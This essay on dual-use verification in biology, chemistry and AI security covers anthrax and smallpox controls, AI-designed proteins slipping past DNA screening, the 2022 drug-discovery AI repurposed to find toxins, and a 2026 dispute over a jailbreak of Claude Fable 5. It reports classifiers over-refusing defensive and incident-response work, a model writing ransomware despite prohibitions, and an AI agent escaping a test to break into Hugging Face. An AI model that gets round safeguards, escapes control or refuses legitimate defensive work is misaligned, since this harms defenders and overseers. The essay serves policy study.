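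Official reports differed on how much the staff were to blame. A Pentagon review in July 2015 found no single root cause. According to Inside Defense's summary, staff appeared to have followed their own protocols correctly, but the protocols for irradiation, testing and preventing contamination were flawed. The Army's December report was harsher. It described a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008 and evidence that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the records behind the death certificates. It named twelve people the Army should consider holding accountable, but concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible.

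Irradiated spores may also be able to repair themselves, so some batches could have passed an honestly conducted test and contained live spores later. Neither the Army nor Sosin could rule this out.

Nobody is known to have caught anthrax from the shipments, though Sosin reported that CDC had recommended preventive treatment for eight people in civilian laboratories. Other laboratories besides Dugway had the same problem. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 incidents of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015. The federal programme that regulates select agents had initially counted only ten of them, and its reporting forms had no way to mark such incidents.

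Regulators tightened the rules in 2017 with a final rule that exempts inactivated material from select-agent controls only if the laboratory uses a validated procedure, supported by data from tests for surviving agent (Federal Register, 2017). The Federal Select Agent Program's current *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins* also requires laboratories to investigate failures and to report immediately any discovered after the material has moved elsewhere.

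The Army had wanted regulators to consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone, because nobody can be completely certain that a batch is dead. The 2017 rule still defines the confirming test as one that shows the material is "free of all viable select agent". Testing part of a batch can't provide enough confidence by itself, so much of it has to come from evidence about the killing procedure.

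Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using a substitute that is less dangerous to begin with. *Avirulent Bacillus anthracis Strain with Molecular Assay Targets* describes a disabled strain that carries the genetic features that the tests detect. Any surviving spores would be far less of a threat, but the strain can replace the real organism only in tests that rely on those features.

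### The argument over live smallpox virus

The argument over smallpox has gone on much longer, and no substitute for the live virus has settled it yet. The disease was declared eradicated in 1980, and the only authorised stocks of live variola, the virus that causes it, are at CDC in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state research centre in Koltsovo, Russia. The dispute is over whether researchers still need the live virus to check tests, drugs and vaccines now that there are no patients.

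In September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee unanimously favoured destroying the smallpox virus, judging that the possible harm from an accidental outbreak or biological warfare outweighed the benefits of research. Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that the committee also thought scientists had alternatives to the live virus. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set a destruction date of 1999. The date passed, and the Assembly authorised "temporary retention", which it has extended ever since.

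Critics regard the research programme as a pretext. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* blames Russia and the United States for refusing to destroy their stocks, and accuses the US government of commissioning an expert study to supply a scientific rationale for a policy it had already chosen. Even sincere research creates some risk, because people have to grow and handle the virus to do it.

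Supporters of retention point out that a suspected smallpox case would be an emergency in which doctors would need a correct diagnosis. A test has to detect variola and distinguish it from related viruses such as monkeypox. WHO slides on the 2020–2023 research programme list work on genetic and protein-based tests, including using variola and monkeypox viruses to refine a test kit. Much of this work may not require live virus. Variola DNA can serve as the positive control for a genetic test, and WHO oversees its distribution to other researchers.

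Drugs are harder to check without the virus, because a piece of DNA can't show whether a drug stops an infection. Nobody can run an ordinary clinical trial either. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved its first smallpox drug in 2018, it relied on studies of animals infected with related viruses for evidence that the drug worked, with support from laboratory work on live variola. Both sides can use this example, because it shows that surrogates can provide most of the evidence for a drug, but also that scientists wanted to check the result against the real virus.

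Synthetic biology has complicated the debate over destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. Inger Damon of CDC and two colleagues argued in 2014 that the world needed more vaccine research because scientists could now recreate the virus, The Scientist reported. According to a 2019 WHO report, synthetic biology is also why the World Health Assembly asked its advisers to look again at what research needed live virus. Being able to recreate the virus makes destruction less final, but it also weakens the case for storage, since a government that urgently needed the virus for research could have it remade.

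Old samples are another reason to doubt that destruction would be complete. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration found smallpox samples that had been in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health since the 1970s, according to National Geographic (2016). The institutes had lost track of them, so destroying the official stocks wouldn't have removed them.

WHO currently supports keeping variola virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the committee's consensus is to retain it for work on both smallpox and mpox. The World Health Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans another review by 2029. WHO inspects both repositories every two years, most recently VECTOR in November 2025 and CDC in April and May 2026.

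The case for keeping live virus now rests more on drugs than on diagnosis. By about 2019, WHO's advisers were already divided over whether diagnostic tests still needed it, but they judged that work on antiviral drugs did. This justification is narrower than a general need for positive controls, and it narrows further with each new drug or vaccine that researchers validate mainly with related viruses.

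### A gap in DNA-synthesis screening

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), a companion paper to the study described here, calls synthesis a key choke point because a digital design must pass through it to become physical material.

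The software works mainly by comparing an order with known threats. AI protein-design tools can propose proteins whose sequences look quite different from a natural protein's but which might still do the same thing. In 2023, before a workshop on AI safety, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, tested whether screening would catch such proteins, working with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker. They used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin and sent the results to four DNA-synthesis companies for screening. The Tech (2025) reports that nearly all of the sequences passed. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

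They took the advice and spent about two years on a repair. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* that October. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and found that existing screens did not catch them consistently. They worked with the makers of the screening software to develop patches, then tested the patches on the variants. GlobalSpec reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the sequences rated most dangerous.

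The variants existed only as computer files. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The study is therefore limited as evidence of the danger, but the files were enough to test the screen, which checks sequences before anyone makes them. The software equivalent is showing that a bug crashes a program without writing an exploit for it.

The files are still a verification artifact. A company could use them to check its own software, and an attacker could use them to learn which kinds of disguise still pass. The researchers put the sensitive data and code under tiered access, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, manages. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. More hazardous material is in a higher tier, and successful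 applicants sign agreements that restrict how they use what they receive. IBBIS can release material later if it stops being dangerous.

*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of the usual open data, so outsiders can still check the results, though less easily and only if the committee trusts them. Some AI developers take a similar approach with their models, giving vetted biologists access to less restricted versions.

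The repair deals with disguised versions of known threats. One expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting the danger of synthetic proteins people might create in future would be a significant challenge. A screen has less to compare those proteins with, and it is harder to see what a safe and convincing test set for them would contain.

### What chemical weapons law permits

Chemists who build detectors, protective clothing or treatments for poisoning first have to ask whether their work is legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

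The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that are highly dangerous and have few or no peaceful uses. A country may make or hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never have more than one tonne in total. It must make those for protective purposes at a small government-approved facility or at one other approved site with a limit of 10 kilograms a year. Countries declare these facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. A country may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members of the convention, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

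Purpose is difficult to verify because a government can describe an offensive programme as defensive. Inspectors can, however, measure whether a stock is within the limit on quantity. A laboratory needs very little of a chemical to test a detector, so a stock of many tonnes would be hard to explain as protective work.

Most users of chemical detectors never need the real chemical. Manufacturers supply harmless simulants that trigger the alarm, so a soldier or firefighter can confirm the device is working. A simulant can't show how the detector would respond to every real agent, particularly in smoke or fuel vapour. Specialised government laboratories therefore test the design against actual agents under containment, and everyone else relies on their results.

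OPCW inspectors send the evidence they collect to designated laboratories that have qualified through regular proficiency tests. In these tests, the organisers add trace amounts of relevant chemicals to ordinary materials such as soil or water, and the laboratories have about two weeks to identify them. The added chemical is often a breakdown product of a weapon, which is much less hazardous than the weapon and is also what inspectors are likely to find. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there, because a false accusation could start an international crisis.

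### Why chemists make small reactions run away

The explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, shows what can happen when a company skips small-scale tests of a runaway reaction. On 19 December 2007 the company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive when the reactor's cooling failed. The reactor burst, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

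The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in its 2009 report that T2 had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction. The company had developed the process in a one-litre laboratory reactor and then moved straight to a production vessel thousands of times larger. When several early batches produced unexpected heat, the company adjusted its procedure, and it later increased the batch size by about a third.

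A small reactor can hide the danger because it has more surface area relative to its volume. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the surface of the vessel. If a vessel becomes ten times wider in every direction, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so each litre has a tenth as much surface to cool it. A mixture that stays at a stable temperature in a flask may produce heat faster than a large vessel can remove it.

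Process-safety laboratories get around this with a *calorimeter*, an instrument that measures heat. One common type keeps the surroundings at nearly the same temperature as the sample, so little heat escapes. A few spoonfuls of mixture then behave more like the contents of a large reactor whose cooling has failed. Engineers use the rates at which heat and pressure rise to calculate how much cooling the plant needs and how large an emergency vent must be.

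After the accident, the Chemical Safety Board had T2's recipe tested in a cell holding about a tenth of a litre. The tests revealed a second reaction, more violent than the intended one, which began if the mixture got hotter than in normal production. T2's emergency vent could not relieve the pressure this reaction produced. The investigators thought a vent that opened at a lower pressure might have released the intended reaction's energy before the second one started. T2 could have run these tests for a small fraction of what the plant cost.

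The company had learned very little about this hazard from the previous 174 batches. A batch with working cooling would usually succeed whether or not the mixture could run away, so a success was like the mistaken test of the age field. Only a test in which the cooling failed could distinguish a safe process from a dangerous one.

Such a test gives the plant's designers measurements that are more useful for protecting a plant than for attacking one.

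### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published by Fabio Urbina and colleagues in March 2022, describes a case closer to exploit code, in which the dangerous result was a list of molecules. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that used AI to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might be misused. The company decided to find out what its own software could do.

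The software proposed molecules and scored them, normally rewarding likely medical benefit and penalising predicted toxicity. For the exercise, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

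The rediscovered agents were a kind of positive control. They showed that the search could find molecules already known to be lethal, which made it more plausible that some of the new ones would also be lethal. The researchers made none of the molecules. Their paper described the experiment in general terms and left out the molecules' structures.

The researchers were warning about an absence of safeguards, not testing a particular fix, so they could make their point with far less than the full output. But because they withheld the list, outside chemists could not check how many of the 40,000 candidates were stable, original or even possible to make. The researchers acknowledged that they had not assessed how anyone would make them. A prediction of toxicity is also much weaker evidence than a measurement, so the list could include a great many errors.

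The more basic objection was that attackers had never been held back by a shortage of molecules. Governments and terrorists have used chemical agents that were already known. For most attackers, the hard parts are obtaining materials, making the agent without poisoning themselves and delivering it, and the demonstration tested none of these. It showed that software could make one stage much easier, and that a company with ordinary commercial tools had not thought about the possibility. Some critics also worried that publishing even a general description would encourage misuse.

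The Chemical Weapons Convention would cover a new agent, because it applies to any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. But the agent might escape routine declarations and inspections, which depend on the schedules. The OPCW held a global conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, and its scientific advisers set up a working group on AI the following year. Developers of general-purpose AI models now also test whether their models would help someone make chemical weapons. Concern about these models has largely overtaken concern about the specialised software used in the 2022 experiment.

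### What software can't borrow

Some of biology's controls depend on knowing who has the dangerous material. Sosin told Congress that US laboratories holding select agents must register, the FBI checks the people who will have access, and regulators track shipments between sites. Staff who work with the most dangerous agents also undergo suitability assessments and continued monitoring. Regulators revise the list of select agents too, and between 2003 and 2015 they added four and removed 23. Writing an exploit requires no comparable licence, and such a rule would be hard to enforce on people who need only a computer.

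When the material is physical, there is also a finite number of samples to find. After the influenza incident, the testing programmes could ask each recipient to confirm in writing that it had destroyed its vials. This worked even though CDC's investigators found the recipient lists inadequate for an immediate recall. A company that accidentally publishes an exploit can ask people to delete it but can't know how many copies they have made.

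Once an exploit is in use, a patch usually protects software users much sooner than a vaccine could protect people from an escaped virus. If H2N2 had spread from a laboratory worker to the public, destroying the remaining vials would have done nothing for those already infected. Health authorities would have had to produce a vaccine and persuade millions of people to take it.

DNA-synthesis screening has some of both problems. Suppliers can update their software as quickly as any other program if they choose to, but an update can't recall DNA they have already shipped.

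## The 2026 dispute over patch tests written by Claude Fable 5

The researchers who tested DNA screening kept their most sensitive files private, so outsiders had to judge the danger partly on trust. The evidence was also private in a June 2026 dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. It was a report by Amazon researchers on what they had got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to do. The government restricted the model, but the only outside expert known to have read the report thought it described ordinary tests of security patches.

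### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the version for general use, had safety classifiers that blocked many security requests. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

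Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers told Anthropic they had found a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

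According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

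US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model couldn't stay available, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

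On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories two days later. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could reproduce the reported results. Almost none of them had read the report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders already did with other models than of what Fable 5 had written.

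Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to request the technical evaluations behind the order and ask whether other public models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for organisations the government had approved. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

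### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether sending a prompt to a model and receiving an answer counts as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same argument in federal court.

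David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller explanation on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined. Sacks added that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

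Tom's Hardware also cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had needed no review by other departments. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

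That answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government's testers could have thought well of the original safeguards overall and still considered one gap serious, but the government hasn't publicly explained its reasoning.

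The reasons for lifting the controls were also brief. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", presumably the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. According to DW, he wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

### Competing accounts of the output

Before the government acted, Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty designer. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the most detailed public description of the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that test the patches, using a process that included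 several manual steps. Moussouris considered this routine defensive work and denied that it was a bypass.

She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). Still, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and outsiders can't check her reading. Amazon has said little publicly. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief welcomed Fable 5 back and wrote that Amazon's testers had helped improve the safeguards, but she didn't discuss what they had found. Amazon does not appear to have published the report since.

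Anthropic's description became more serious over time. On the night of the order, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and did not mention exploit code. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, it wrote that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. It called this a borderline case, in which the technique had reached work that the safeguards block only as a precaution.

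Administration officials described something much larger, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened Mythos' full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Axios' sources spoke only of "portions" of Mythos, so even the accounts unfavourable to Anthropic differ on how much of it the researchers reached.

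### What could be true of the same code

Moussouris and Anthropic may well be describing the same code, since one script can be both a patch test and a demonstration of an exploit, as with the age field. Neither has said what the code did to the vulnerable program. It might have caused a harmless crash or given whoever ran it control of the machine, and either term could apply in both cases.

It is also unclear how much of the code Fable 5 wrote. Moussouris's wording suggests that the researchers made the scripts from the model's output. Anthropic wrote that the model produced the demonstration, and CyberScoop paraphrases Moussouris as saying that the researchers got Fable 5 to make the scripts. All three accounts could be roughly right if the model wrote most of the code and people assembled it. But the more the researchers had to add, the less the episode shows about what an unskilled attacker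 could get from the model.

The disagreement over whether this was a jailbreak is partly about words. Anthropic accepts that the researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block. Moussouris thinks the safeguards shouldn't have blocked it. These views are compatible, and Sacks's statement that a partner got past the guardrails is consistent with either.

The claim that the technique opened Mythos's full abilities conflicts with the account of Anthropic, which says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. The Amazon results, as Moussouris describes them, couldn't establish that claim. Known and planted flaws are useful for a controlled test, but they don't show whether the technique would help someone find and exploit an unknown flaw in important software. Officials may have had other evidence, since nobody has made public what the other five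 companies found. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

thezvi, who thinks nothing went wrong, sets out the best argument on the other side. If a safeguard fails, the first thing to get through may be harmless and the next may not be. He proposes an experiment to settle the matter. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos had exploited and weaker models could not. Without being told where the flaw was, they would see whether the technique got Fable 5 to do any better than those weaker models. Anthropic's public account of its tests doesn't include an experiment of this kind.

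The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call from officials gave no details. Anthropic kept Fable 5 available until the letter arrived, and it argued to officials that the jailbreak was simple and could be done with other models. Officials may have taken that as a refusal. The government's lack of detail is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because Anthropic already had a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

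### Anthropic's retest

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models.

If this is right, Fable 5 would have given an attacker nothing in this case that other models didn't already offer, as the open letter's signatories had argued. However, Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the amount of help each model received. A model that succeeded once in fifty tries "could produce" the demonstration, but would be much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeded every time.

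The retest used a bug that every model can exploit, so it couldn't reveal differences between models on harder bugs, such as those in Lee and Brumley's benchmark, where Mythos Preview did far better than any public model. The retest is good evidence that this particular demonstration was not special, but weak evidence about what else the technique might have obtained.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. On 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity of this one as contested. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could learn it. Judging by the retest, Amazon's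 technique would score low on the first measure, but it might score higher on the last because the press had described it widely by mid-June.

### The new classifier and its cost

Although Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor, it worked with the government to train a new safety classifier against it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for the same work.

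When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the disputed demonstration in Anthropic's retest. The classifier therefore does little to stop anyone from getting this demonstration. It is mainly useful against requests that Fable 5 would handle better than Opus 4.8, and the retest didn't cover those.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and said it would try to reduce these false positives. It didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the 99% figure against the increase in false positives. In mid-June Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt "would only weaken the model for defense". Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but some programmers with ordinary bugs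 now get answers from a weaker model.

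## The case for letting models write the test

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, objects to blocking patch tests because she regards the test as part of the repair. Her post on the export controls describes a "find, fix, and test loop" that defenders run every day. A programmer finds a flaw, changes the code, tries to exploit the flaw again, and revises the code if the exploit still works. If a model helps find and fix the flaw but refuses to test the fix, the programmer has to take its patch on trust. Willison, an independent developer, makes the related point that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

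### What a repair loses without its test

The programmer Dan Abramov describes how this can go wrong with an ordinary bug in code that scrolls a web page. Claude rewrote some conditions, then changed smooth scrolling to instant, and each time wrongly announced that it had solved the problem. Abramov blames the lack of a "repro", a set of steps that reliably shows whether the bug is still happening. He adds that human engineers, himself included, make the same mistake.

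Abramov knew the fixes had failed because he could still see the bug, but a security hole often has no visible symptoms. A program with a missing permission check works normally for everyone who stays within their permissions, so a wrong patch can look right for years.

Testing can also improve the patch, because coding agents use the results to revise it. An agent that can't trigger the flaw loses that feedback. This is one reason to believe Moussouris's claim that nobody can remove the ability to write such tests without making models worse at fixing bugs. Another is that a model has to work out which inputs reach a flaw and what they do there to repair it properly, and this is most of what it needs to know to write the test.

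Sometimes the test already exists. Meta (2025) describes using AI to patch bugs found by *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until one crashes it. The last step is to run that input again and confirm that the program no longer crashes. But a model that finds a flaw by reading the code has no such input, so somebody has to write one.

Moussouris's claim is about removing the ability from the model, but Anthropic's classifier leaves the ability in place and blocks requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. She could therefore be right about the model even though the classifier works, and the drawback would then be that the classifier also blocks harmless requests.

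She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders bear most of that cost, because their daily work is routine coding and debugging. She also says most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. Even so, she doesn't want Anthropic to remove every safeguard, only those most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

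In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the export controls, accepts that a PoC can be a blueprint for breaking into a system but says it also helps security teams protect one. He says only the Mythos models could turn PoCs into fully autonomous attacks. That would be a reason to let Fable 5 write tests and reserve the more dangerous work for vetted users. However, this difference comes largely from Anthropic's safeguards, not from the underlying model. His distinction therefore supports loosening the safeguards on writing tests while keeping those on turning them into attacks.

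### Confirming that a flaw is real

Defenders also want to try an attack before they have a patch. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, according to the Russian news report *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026). The faulty code may be out of an attacker's reach, the flaw may appear only in a rare configuration, or it may allow much less than the developers fear. Defenders can use a controlled attack to find out whether any of these is the case and how urgent the repair is, and later to help check that the update works.

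The flood of AI-assisted reports that open-source maintainers described in the spring makes this more important. A model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer who acts on it loses time they could have spent on a real one.

In an account published by Sophos, a researcher describes carefully confirming a flaw before reporting it. The researcher suspected that an earlier fix had missed one route through a program, where the code for sending administrative emails didn't properly check whose accounts it could affect. Someone who only read the code could easily have remained unsure, but the researcher reproduced the flaw on a private, disposable copy of the program with test accounts made for the purpose. The researcher wrote that "a proof of concept exists to remove doubt" and should never touch other people's systems or data.

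### Refusals after vetting

AI companies usually answer that people with a legitimate need can apply for trusted access. In July 2026, however, researchers complained that models responded inconsistently even to vetted users. Antipov reports that the same request might get a detailed answer one day, a cut-down one another day and a refusal on a third. Specialists then spent their time rewording requests and justifying their work instead of analysing code. They asked AI companies for wider access for vetted teams and a clearer explanation of what was allowed.

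Anthropic's guidance from that summer, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, classed exploiting vulnerabilities as "high risk dual use" and blocked it by default. Users could apply to have the block lifted, but Anthropic acknowledged that "approved users may still experience blocks on legitimate work".

Safeguards can also fail in the other direction. In April a professional security tester asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about new configuration options in the programming tool Git, and a safeguard blocked the question. Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied to its programme, but still prohibited some work, including writing ransomware. The model wrote ransomware for him anyway, according to *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026). Blocking a harmless question and then allowing plainly prohibited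 work is hard to defend, whatever one's view of patch tests. Still, his experience supports better safeguards at least as much as it supports fewer.

These complaints can't show how often vetted users are refused, and the people who complain are probably not typical. Some researchers told reporters that the filters hardly mattered to them, because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and looked for the flaws themselves. Others had separate reasons to avoid commercial models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit dealer Crowdfense, said his colleagues prefer local models for finding and exploiting bugs, to keep the material under their control. An unpublished vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so they might keep that work in-house even if every commercial model would do it.

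### Hugging Face's attack logs

A refusal at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, attracted much more attention that month, though it involved forensic analysis rather than patch testing. An AI agent had broken into the company's systems, and the security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The team wanted AI models to reconstruct what had happened, including which credentials the agent had touched and which actions were decoys.

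According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they blocked the analysis because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The team finished the analysis in hours, though such work would usually take days.

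Hugging Face had a stronger case for getting help than most people who ask for a patch test. The intruder already had every command in the log, so explaining those commands would have helped attackers very little. But a test for an unpatched flaw may be an attack nobody has written before, so someone can think the refusals at Hugging Face were a mistake and still want models to refuse to write exploits.

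The safeguards failed for a reason that also applies to tests. Hugging Face wrote that they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and a safeguard that reacts to attack code in a log is likely to react to it in a test as well. A team that has just found a security hole in a running service may also have as little time to deal with a classifier blocking its requests as a team investigating a break-in.

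The company also complained that its attacker followed no usage policy, while AI models refused its own staff's requests. When it wrote this, it didn't know that the attacker was OpenAI's own AI, which had escaped from a test. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards for that test. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether safeguards on public models slow criminals down.

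Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet a capable self-hosted model before they need it, but said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that responders can't have "tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had already opposed restricting them. David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Fable 5 because someone got past its guardrails, now said that guardrails had impaired defensive security. Both complaints could be fair if the safeguards were blocking the wrong requests.

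In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said the problem was that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. Anthropic has since listed incident response among the uses that vetted defenders can apply for, and it aims to decide on applications within two days. That is a long wait during a break-in, so a team would have to apply in advance.

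Cisco Talos points out that most organisations couldn't have switched models as Hugging Face did, because they lack the hardware and expertise. It recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse. Those records would be better evidence than the accounts published so far, which mostly come from people who found another tool and completed the job. These accounts describe delays and frustration, but none describes a break-in that a refused test would have prevented. Teams with no alternative may suffer more but are less likely to publish an account.

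### Whose code, and how complete a test

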